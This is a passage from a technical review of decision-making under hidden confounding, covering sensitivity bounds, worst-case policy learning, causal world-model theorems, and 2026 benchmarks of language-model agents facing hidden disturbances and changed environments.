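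In the casino the overall odds of choosing M1 are 1 to 1. The gamblers who would win on M1 must then choose it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + Γ). Since 7.5% of all gamblers choose M1 and win, at most 0.075(1 + Γ) of all gamblers would win on it. Similar reasoning about the losers and the lower limit gives these ranges:

| Limit on Γ | Possible payout rate of M1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 11.3% to 22.5% |
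| 3 | 10% to 30% |
| 5 | 9% to 45% |
| None | 7.5% to 57.5% |

The inspectors' conclusion holds for any Γ below 3. In the casino Γ is exactly 3, because only a quarter of the gamblers who would win on M1 choose it. M1 pays out 30% under random assignment, so the conclusion is wrong.

The inspectors could not have calculated this Γ from the records. Aloui, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* that observational data alone cannot show whether hidden confounding exists. Karlsson and Krijthe's test, which compares many hospitals, can detect it only by assuming that the hospitals' mechanisms vary independently. Kallus and Zhou make the judgement about Γ more concrete by asking whether the records might omit a variable that affects the odds of treatment as much as, say, age does.

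Anyone who borrows a value of Γ from another study should check how that study defines Γ. Aloui and colleagues define it by comparing people with different values of the hidden variable. No finite Γ describes the casino under that definition, because drunkenness and the blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler chooses.

A small trial can replace some of this guesswork, even if only its treatments and outcomes are available. Aloui and colleagues train a model on a large set of records, give it an artificial confounder, and require its predicted outcomes to follow the same distribution as those in the trial. In a simple simulation, this brought the model's estimates closer to the true effects.

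### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Hormone replacement therapy shows the risk of acting on confounded records. As Kallus and Zhou recount, an observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones. A parallel clinical trial had to stop its hormone arm early because of a dangerous rise in heart disease, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

Kallus and Zhou propose a method for learning a treatment policy from such records without making patients worse off. It works as follows:

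1. Choose a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care, and a limit on Γ.
2. For each candidate policy, find the pattern of confounding within that limit that makes the policy look worst compared with the baseline.
3. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

The baseline scores zero, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy's worst case cannot be below zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy therefore does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof assumes the true confounding lies within the chosen limit, outcomes are bounded, every patient has some chance of each treatment, and the set of candidate policies is not too flexible.

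The price of this safety is visible in the clinic whose records omit patients' ages. Physicians gave treatment 0 to 20% of patients, none of whom recovered, and treatment 1 to the other 80%, a quarter of whom did. With no limit on Γ, the recovery rate if everyone got treatment 0 could be anything from 0% to 80%. For treatment 1 it could be 20% to 40%. The true rates are 40% and 20%. Different rules lead to different choices:

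| Rule | Choice | Guarantee | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst-case recovery rate | Treatment 1 | At least 20% recover | 20% |
| Do no worse than treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | No loss against treatment 1 | 20% |
| Do no worse than treatment 0 | Treatment 0 | No loss against treatment 0 | 40% |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | Treatment 0 for a random 60% of patients, treatment 1 for the rest | At most 24 percentage points below the better treatment | 32% |

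Every guarantee holds, but a clinic that starts from treatment 1 never discovers that it could double its recovery rate. The last rule mixes the treatments because treatment 0 could turn out up to 40 points worse than treatment 1 or up to 60 points better. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret randomises if the bounds on the effect include zero, and gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same treatment if they exclude zero.

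Tighter bounds make the policies less cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) improves on Kallus and Zhou's estimator. In its simulations, only the new estimator remained robust as confounding grew stronger.

#### Sequences of decisions

Worst-case reasoning becomes harder when each action also affects the next situation. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the video game Pong as an example. An expert program sees the whole screen, while a learner watches recordings of the expert's play with the opponent's side masked. The expert hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. Li and colleagues trained two ordinary Q-networks on the masked recordings, and neither learned to play effectively.

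Their alternative applies the bound from the casino at every step. For an action x in situation s, it calculates a lower limit on the total future reward:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · [r + d · V(next)] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [r_min + d · V(worst)]

P(x | s) is how often the expert takes x in situation s, r is the average reward when it does, and d discounts later rewards. V is the lower limit for the best action in a situation, averaged over the situations that followed x in the recordings. When the expert did something else, the recordings don't show what x would have led to, so the formula assumes the lowest possible reward, r_min, followed by the worst possible situation.

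Li and colleagues turned this formula into a training rule for a Q-network. In Pong, the resulting policy focuses on the ball and its own paddle. Across twelve Atari games in which the learner saw less than the expert, the new network consistently outperformed the standard one. These scores do not test the guarantee, because the algorithm estimates the worst situation by random sampling and can miss it. The formula is also extremely pessimistic about any action the expert rarely takes, so the learner is unlikely to find a good strategy that the expert neglected.

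A learner can be less pessimistic if the recordings contain a proxy for the hidden variable, as the storage tank's temperature is for the weather. In simulations reported in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy that used a proxy kept earning high rewards as confounding grew stronger, while a policy that ignored it did worse and worse.

### Checking an action before taking it

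An agent can also check, before each action, whether it has enough evidence to predict the effect. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a program that does this for language-model agents that use software tools. Existing safeguards check that a command is well formed and permitted. CIVeX checks whether a given causal graph and the available records are enough to establish that the command will help. It returns one of four verdicts:

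- **Execute**, if the graph shows how to remove the confounding, the lower confidence limit on the benefit is at least zero, and the cost is acceptable.
- **Reject**, if the graph shows how to remove the confounding but the benefit or the cost fails its test.
- **Experiment**, if hidden confounding prevents an estimate but the action is cheap and reversible.
- **Abstain**, if hidden confounding prevents an estimate and the action is too costly or irreversible.

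For example, an agent may propose adding an index to speed up a database. If the graph shows that only the volumes of queries and writes affect both the decision and the speed, CIVeX adjusts for them. In Rovai's example, it estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85, and approves the action. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause, CIVeX would call for an experiment.

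Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about databases, servers and similar systems. In the "adversarial" cases, he set the hidden confounder so that harmful actions looked helpful in the records and helpful ones looked harmful. A false execution means carrying out a harmful action. The score counts correct refusals as well as useful actions, so an agent that never acts still scores above zero.

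| Method | False executions, moderate | Score, moderate | False executions, adversarial | Score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Policy gate that ignores the graph | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
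| Never acts | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

The policy gate's collapse is weak evidence about how it would perform in ordinary work, because Rovai built the adversarial cases so that the observed association would have the wrong sign. Under moderate confounding, the same gate did as well as perfect knowledge would have and beat CIVeX, which missed useful actions because it was too cautious. Opus lost points in the adversarial cases mainly because it abstained where CIVeX ran an experiment.

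In the adversarial cases, CIVeX outscored never acting only because it could call for experiments. When Rovai replaced every "experiment" verdict with "abstain", the score fell from 2.23 to 0.99, the same as never acting. The simulated experiments were ideal, since the simulator supplied clean randomised data on request. A real agent would have to run such trials itself and deal with drift, small samples and side effects.

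CIVeX relies on a correct graph. Rovai tested it with graphs that wrongly marked some measured confounders as hidden, and it approved fewer useful actions but still made no false executions. But that kind of error makes CIVeX more cautious. If the graph left out a real hidden confounder, CIVeX would treat the biased estimate as sound and might approve and certify a harmful action.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

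Anchor regression can make useful predictions without recovering causal effects, but CIVeX needs a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. It has these assumptions:

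- The decision affects the agent's reward directly, and not by changing anything else in the environment.
- The best decision rule depends on how the environment behaves. An agent that wants the highest yield and can always get it by turning the dial all the way up would fail this condition.
- The agent responds optimally to every "local" intervention on the environment, including interventions on variables it cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant. The agent must also respond optimally to any random mixture of such interventions.

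Under these assumptions, an observer who sees only the agent's decision rules under the different interventions can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. This holds in almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable never affects the average reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the agent's loss when that loss is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can work out the best decision rule for any intervention.

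#### How decisions reveal causes

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether the storage tank is hot or cold, and wins 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells it that the weather will be warm, except that with probability q the experimenter will chill the tank instead. The agent should bet on "hot" as long as

(1 − q) · P(hot | do(warm)) > ½

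If the agent switches to "cold" at q = 0.375, its bets imply that P(hot | do(warm)) is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The experimenter then repeats the test with cold weather, this time heating the tank with probability q. If the agent switches from "cold" to "hot" at q = 0.375, the implied probability of a hot tank in cold weather is 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so the experimenter can conclude from the bets alone that the weather affects the tank.

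The same approach works further back along the causal chain. The intuition, according to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that an agent that keeps control of its reward must account for how the reward depends on its direct causes, then for what affects those causes, and so on through everything upstream.

#### When the decision changes the environment

The first assumption excludes the heater agent, whose dial affects the yield through the vessel. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such cases and shows how to apply it to sequences of decisions in environments the agent only partly observes. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler controller, which earns its reward by making the lawn moist.

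#### What the agent knows about the change

In the basic version of Richens and Everitt's argument, the agent is told exactly what has changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to work out how it affects diagnosis.

A perfect causal model lets an agent respond to a disturbance it knows about, but does not by itself reveal a hidden one. Suppose the heater agent knows every equation in its system. It can hit its target exactly if someone tells it the weather, but otherwise it can only leave the dial at 10 and miss by 16.

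Richens and Everitt note that their theorem also covers agents that have to infer the change. If an agent does well without being told, it would do at least as well if told, so its decisions still reveal a causal model. But this argument assumes an agent that already copes with hidden changes, and in some environments no such agent can exist. For example, when an attacker heats the vessel and cools the tank so that their sum stays constant, an agent that sees only the sum cannot respond correctly.

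*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats known and unknown changes separately. When the change is specified, it uses a causal model to calculate how well a policy would perform. When the change is unknown, the agent maintains a joint probability distribution over the system's state and the change, and updates it as it observes more. The agent then has to estimate the disturbance, so all the limits of such estimation apply.

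#### Should agents learn causal models explicitly?

The theorem supports causal learning in one respect, because it implies that no training method can produce an agent that adapts to all these changes if the training data cannot determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that learns to predict a label from some features. Ordinary training data show how the two vary together, but usually not which causes the other, and the right response to some changes depends on which it is. Training an agent to be this robust therefore requires interventions, data from changed conditions, or extra assumptions.

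The theorem describes what an observer could extract from the agent's decisions. An ordinary neural network could encode the same information without any component that looks like a graph, so the theorem doesn't show that a programmer should build in a causal graph or an explicit procedure for learning one. Richens and Everitt also warn that rewarding an agent for doing well in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

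The theorem also assumes far more robustness than most tasks require. Rapid Motor Adaptation, for example, helps a robot adapt without identifying the physical conditions it faces. Shen and colleagues point out that identifying causal effects takes stronger assumptions than robust prediction does. These results are compatible with the theorem, because their method, DRIG, protects only against shifts of limited size in directions that appeared in training. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a narrower range of changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but not a complete model.

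Experiments give mixed support for using explicit causal structure. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned models of an environment with and without a causal graph, using matched training data. When the models could observe everything, the graph had no direct benefit, even in conditions unlike those in training. When they could observe only part of the environment, the correct graph limited how far errors spread and helped when the layout changed. The graph was therefore most useful when something was hidden, which is also when it is hardest to learn. According to the paper, learning robust causal representations from correlated low-level sensors is practically intractable when the agent can make only a few interventions.

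## What tests of language-model agents have found

Richens and Everitt's theorem describes what an agent must have learned if it adapts well, but it doesn't show which agents adapt well. In 2026 several groups tested agents built on language models in simulated worlds. These agents read the results so far, choose the next action and write out their conclusions. The groups wrote the worlds themselves, so they could check an agent's predictions, causal graph and choice of trials against the truth.

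### A laboratory with a hidden disturbance

CausaLab, the simulated laboratory of Yang and colleagues, is the closest of these tests to the heater system. It contains crystals whose properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The simulator draws a new causal graph and new equations for each episode, so an agent can't rely on what it has read about real crystals. An episode with four variables (three properties and the frequency) works as follows:

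1. The agent receives two records of earlier measurements.
2. It makes up to 12 interventions on one crystal. Each is a shift intervention on one property.
3. At every step it writes down its current hypothesis: a list of arrows, an equation for the frequency, and the coefficients.
4. It reads the properties of a second crystal and predicts that crystal's frequency. The same equations govern both crystals, but the base values of their properties differ.

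In some versions, the simulator also includes a hidden disturbance, H, which the agent's instructions do not mention. After every intervention, the simulator draws a new value of H and adds a fixed multiple of it to one or more variables, and the change spreads to everything downstream.

The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, with 50 episodes in each row. Precision is the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent found.

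| Version | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No H | 48% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| H shifts one property | 50% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| H shifts two properties | 48% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| H shifts three properties | 48% | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| H ranges over ±0.5 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| H ranges over ±5 | 54% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| H ranges over ±50 | 52% | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| H shifts the frequency | 26% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
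| H shifts two variables, including the frequency | 28% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| H shifts three variables, including the frequency | 40% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Each accuracy comes from 50 episodes, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is about 10. The accuracies of 40% to 54% when H did not affect the frequency are therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 48% without H. When H could shift the frequency, accuracy fell to 26% and 28% in two rows, a little over two standard errors below 48%, and to 40% in the last row, which could be due to chance. With the rows pooled, the agent was right in 31% of the 150 episodes in which H could shift the frequency and 49% of the 300 in which H shifted only other variables, a difference of 3.6 standard errors.

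Recall also still falls when H is present, averaging 0.58 over the nine versions with H, compared with 0.78 without. Yang and colleagues do not report how much recall varied between episodes, but even with the largest possible variation, the gap would be about three standard errors. Precision does not clearly change. These graphs have 4.5 arrows on average, so the agent misses about two with H and about one without, and it adds fewer than one false arrow in either case.

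The heater system suggests why predictions can stay accurate while the graph gets worse. The equation Y = 10 + 3B + C is exact in any weather, so an agent that reads B and C can predict the yield of a new unit without noticing H. This would also explain why accuracy did not fall when H became a hundred times larger. But the weather disturbs the equations for B and C, which makes it harder to see that A affects B.

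#### Errors the agent may not have been able to avoid

It is unclear how far 31% is from the best possible score, because Yang and colleagues do not state whether H also shifts the frequency of the second crystal, which the agent has to predict. If H shifts that frequency and nothing else, the agent can't learn H's value from any reading, and even a perfect agent would fail. If H also shifts one of the properties, the agent still can't separate H's effect from that crystal's unknown base value. If H does not affect the second crystal, the errors come from a badly estimated equation, and repeated trials would have reduced them.

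The instructions also make the task harder. They describe each property as a base value plus the influences of other properties, with no term for a disturbance. They also tell the agent to build its equation by causal reasoning and "NOT by curve-fitting". This advice is reasonable when the data are exact, but when H is present the agent needs to average repeated trials and fit its equations to the results.

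The hypothesis form accepts only the named properties and the frequency, so an agent that correctly suspected a hidden influence would have had nowhere to enter it. CausaLab measures how much H damages an agent's answers, but not whether the agent noticed it.

#### Stopping early

In tests without H, GPT-5-mini used only about half of its available interventions, whether it succeeded or failed. When it failed, its final hypothesis tended to contradict its own measurements. Yang and colleagues then had the agent check its hypothesis against its data before answering, and accuracy rose from 48% to 60% (from 24 to 30 successes in 50 episodes). The difference is only 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of runs are independent, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

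They did not measure this step with H present. The step would then have to allow for noise, because an agent that required an exact match would reject the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues tested H only on GPT-5-mini. Their strongest model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, got 94% of its four-variable predictions right without H, but these tests don't show how much H would have lowered its accuracy. GPT-5.2 could predict accurately without recovering the full mechanism, because observation was enough to learn the equation it needed. It had to intervene to learn the rest of the graph. With 12 records and no interventions, it predicted every frequency correctly but found only 49% of the arrows. With three records and three interventions, it predicted 96% of frequencies correctly and found 95% of the arrows.

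### Newer models and hidden causes

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a related problem. The output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen because of a hidden cause. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals. It has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find a fix. Samples this large average out most random variation, so the main dangers are confounded records, filtered records and measurements that don't track the true objective. The simulator assigns causal roles to the controls at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

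A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best fix would bring. The table shows how far three models got in their first run over 54 such systems.

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, on its own, a control that acts on the cause | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Tried a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% |
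| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the mechanism correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% |

The two GPT models usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the first one needed. Opus more often failed to test the right control or tested it in the wrong direction. In some of these systems, the association in the records has the opposite sign to the true effect, as it did in the clinic's records.

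When a system had one hidden cause that the agent could reach through only one setting, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 83% of the time. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model fixed more than 6% of the systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested the top ones fixed 51% of the systems overall, close to the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53% over three runs. The script had all its data in memory, whereas the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they ran code on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of complete success, meaning a working fix and a correct explanation, rose from 41% to 56%.

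*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models a design problem with hidden confounders. Each model designs drones, sends up to 200 of them on trial missions, and submits a final design. In one family of scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and how often they fail, so altitude looks more important than it is. Averaged over all scenarios, the best model's drones survived 68% of the time, while the best possible designs would have survived 78–85%.

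In that family, only two attempts reached the best survival rate, and both scored zero for causal reasoning in the agent's written explanation. Other language models scored the explanations and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, so small differences in score mean little. But the two zeros fit the pattern in CausaLab, where agents could get the answer without identifying the mechanism.

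### Rules that change without warning

The disturbance in CausaLab is present throughout the agent's experiments. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a hidden rule after the agent has had a chance to learn it. Each case lists several measurements, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. The rule uses a few of the measurements to determine how much each action earns. Before each batch of cases, the agent can "probe" by inventing cases and seeing what all four actions would earn. After the batch, its history keeps a record of its earnings but not the cases.

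At some point, one relevant measurement stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. The researchers don't tell the agent about the change, but they ask it to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. They then compare each description with the true rule.

In the table, random choices would score 0, and the best possible score is 100. The last column shows how accurately the agent identified what had changed.

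| Model | Score | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
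| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

Six models scored clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. The scores recovered only partly and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

The incomplete recovery is stronger evidence of a weakness than the first drop, because even an ideal detector needs some observations after a change, and an agent that waits for its earnings to fall has to lose something before it can react. But the agents could have checked for changes without waiting for a loss. As long as the rule stays the same, the same case always earns the same amounts, so a different result from a single repeated probe proves that something has changed. An agent could have repeated a few old probes before every batch, but GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per episode on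 average.

The agent gave identical descriptions of the rule before and after the change in 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could assess. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were also better at noticing that a new measurement mattered than at noticing that the effect of an old one had reversed. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in 4.1%.

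#### Why more probing did not help

Wang and colleagues next required a minimum number of probes before every batch. The average number of distinct probes per episode rose from 33.9 to 53.8, and repeated probes increased too, but the average score fell by 2 points. When they instead left the old cases in the agent's history, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Because the agents could learn from useful evidence they were given, Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably chose uninformative probes, though the study did not measure probe quality directly.

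The explanation fits how these rules work. If an agent varies a measurement it already understands, it learns nothing about the others. It also has to choose old cases whose earnings would differ under a new rule, and a quota doesn't help it choose them. Within most of the stronger models, the agent identified the change better in episodes with more repeated probes. This correlation may not mean that repeating probes helps, since an agent that already suspects a change has a reason to repeat them.

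Extra evidence can also mislead. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could see the old cases. It cut its own probing more than any other model, and it may have relied on cases that the change had made obsolete. Removing the change raised the average score by 6.2 points but barely affected the weakest models, which had not learned the first rule well enough to lose much when it changed.

### Familiar tasks in altered surroundings

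Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their program, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has solved, finds something the solution relied on, and changes it. For example, a folder the agent would normally write to may become read-only. The instructions and the test of success stay the same. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can solve it at least once in several attempts.

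They tested seven models on pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The figures are average success rates.

| Collection | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of success on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4%, but on the altered versions GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2%.

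The researchers then reran the Endless Terminals tasks and described the change in the instructions, without suggesting what to do about it. This closed 71.7% of the gap on average. Most of the loss therefore came from discovering and interpreting the change, and the rest from working around it.

#### Recognising a change and acting on it

Noticing the change was only part of the agents' difficulty. Singh and colleagues used a language model to label each step of the agents' work on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. The table compares two of the models they tested.

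| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Solved the altered task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised the change equally often, but Grok frequently did not then revise its approach. The weaker models were more likely to retry an approach that had already failed, and they gave up sooner. The judge was based on GPT-5.5, which had also supplied the solutions from which AGNI built the tasks, so a small difference in GPT-5.5's favour would be suspect. But the 30-point gap in revision is large, and the success rates, which come from automatic tests, also favour GPT-5.5.

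#### Training on altered tasks

Ordinary training did not close the gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 terminal tasks, and then repeated the training with altered tasks in half of the places. These are its success rates on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not seen:

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
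| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original, half altered | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Each task in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Each task in both forms, and the agent labels the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last row, the agent labelled every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding particular patterns of these labels added little. The improvement carried over only weakly to other tasks. Training on both forms raised success on the altered TB-Lite tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. Training on changed conditions clearly helps with similar changes, as it did for the robots and drones whose controllers learned from varied simulations, but these results don't show that it produces a general ability to adapt.

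### How much trace each change leaves

The three kinds of hidden change differ in how easily an agent could notice them.

| Test | What changes | What the agent sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausaLab | H takes a new value after every intervention | Slightly different readings | Repeating a setting |
| AdaExploreBench | The rule changes once | Lower earnings | Repeating an old probe |
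| AGNI | One part of the system differs from the start | An unexpected result, such as a failed write | Investigating the unexpected result |

A terminal agent usually encounters the changed part just by doing its task, as happened in 91% to 99% of attempts, depending on the collection. The result often indicates where to look. A fall in earnings, by contrast, suggests that something is wrong but not which measurement is responsible. In CausaLab, the agent may have no undisturbed trials for comparison and can easily mistake a disturbed reading for an ordinary effect of its intervention.

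The results are consistent with the idea that fainter traces make a change harder to handle, since many agents in AdaExploreBench did not report any change, while most of the terminal agents recognised one. But the tests also used different models and tasks, and none varied only the strength of the trace. Telling the terminal agents about the change came closest to doing so, and this stronger clue helped a great deal.

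### How well agents design experiments

An agent that overlooks a disturbance might simply be bad at experiments in general. Two benchmarks test this in systems with no hidden causes.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small set of noisy observations and a few hard interventions on systems of four to seven variables, then asked for the causal graph. For comparison, they combined a simple rule for choosing interventions with PC, a standard algorithm that works out which variables are directly linked by testing which ones are independent given others.

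| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 67% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 19% | 23% |
| Random graphs | 35% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 scored no better than random graphs, although random graphs score high here because the true graphs have so many arrows. Both models drew many false arrows, unlike GPT-5-mini in CausaLab. One likely reason is that the observations here contained random noise, while CausaLab's data are exact unless H is present. Missing arrows therefore can't be assumed to be the typical error of language-model agents.

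Neither statistical tools nor the ability to intervene raised Sonnet's score. Tools for calculating correlations and testing independence lowered its combined score from 32% to 28%, because it ran more tests and made fewer interventions. Without those tools, Sonnet scored 36% when it could only observe and 32% when it could also intervene. With only eight systems at each of six levels of difficulty, this last comparison is weak evidence that interventions did harm.

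#### Where the errors arise

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on finding the direct causes of an outcome within a budget. To test one candidate cleanly, an agent varies it while holding all the others fixed. If the agent lets the others respond, it measures the candidate's total effect and can mistake an indirect cause for a direct one.

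Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it received data from controlled experiments, and in 9 when the data came from uncontrolled experiments on the same systems. When it had to design the experiments itself, it usually ran no controlled ones. Liu and colleagues traced 94.4% of the errors in linear systems, and 84.5% of those in nonlinear systems, to the design of the experiments.

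The 94.4% figure depends on how Liu and colleagues count. Their method ignores passive observations, which are enough to solve the task when every variable is visible. When they ran the right regression on data the agents had already collected, and gave the agents credit for it, the share of errors they attributed to design fell to 31%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had enough data but never did the analysis. Most of the errors also came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

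Regression on passive data works in this benchmark only because no unobserved confounder biases it. The agents neglected controlled experiments, which they would need most if hidden causes were possible.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies in linear systems:

- Increasing the budget 125 times raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of episodes at the largest budget included a controlled experiment. The agent tested more candidates in the same careless way.
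- Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once raised exact answers from 21% to 64%. The share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%.
- A written five-step procedure led three models that had run no controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems.

GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without any of this help and was right every time on the 15 systems used for that comparison, so poor experimental design is not inherent to language-model agents. But those systems were linear, with nothing hidden. In ACED, where causes were hidden, GPT-6 Astra completed fewer than half of the tasks.

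The newest model Singh and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, but the only results so far for noise that changes after every intervention are for GPT-5-mini. Repeating CausaLab's hidden-noise tests on a model such as GPT-6 Astra would show whether better experimental design also protects an agent from H.

### What a fair test should record

In the heater system, an agent can control the yield perfectly while misunderstanding how it works. Suppose it reads the tank before setting the dial, and fits an equation to the dial setting, the tank's temperature and the yield. It will find

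Y = 6A + 4C − 35

This fits every trial exactly, because the weather can be worked out from C. The agent can use it to hit a yield of 105 every time, but it will conclude that warming the tank by one degree adds 4 to the yield, when the true effect is 1. Another agent might know every equation but have to set the dial before it can read the tank, and so miss by 16 every time. A test that recorded only the yield would rank the first agent higher, and a test that recorded only the graph would rank the second higher.

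A fair test should therefore keep four scores.

A test of noticing should measure whether the agent reports that something outside its model is affecting the readings, and how many trials it takes to do so. The test should include episodes with no disturbance, since an agent that always reports one would otherwise get full marks. The agent also needs a place to record its suspicion, which CausaLab's hypothesis form does not provide.

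A test of diagnosis checks whether the agent identified where the disturbance entered. In the heater system, the right answer is a shared influence on the vessel and the tank. If the data cannot distinguish between two explanations, the agent should get full credit for naming both and no credit for correctly guessing one.

**Mechanism recovery** measures whether the arrows and coefficients in an agent's causal model are correct. Tests should count missing and false arrows separately, because an agent that is too cautious and one that guesses can get the same combined score.

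**Outcome** is how close the agent came to the best result that its information allowed. A test should not penalise the heater agent for missing by 16 when it has no evidence about the weather. CausaLab's accuracy with H has no such best result to be compared with.

None of the tests with hidden changes measures all four.

| Test | Noticing | Diagnosis | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
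| CausaLab | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AdaExploreBench | Partly, by comparing descriptions of the rule | Yes | Partly: relevant factors and their directions | Yes |
| AGNI | Yes, by a language-model judge | Yes, by the same judge | No | Yes |
| ACED | No | Yes, by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause | Partly: directions of effects and misleading correlations | Yes |

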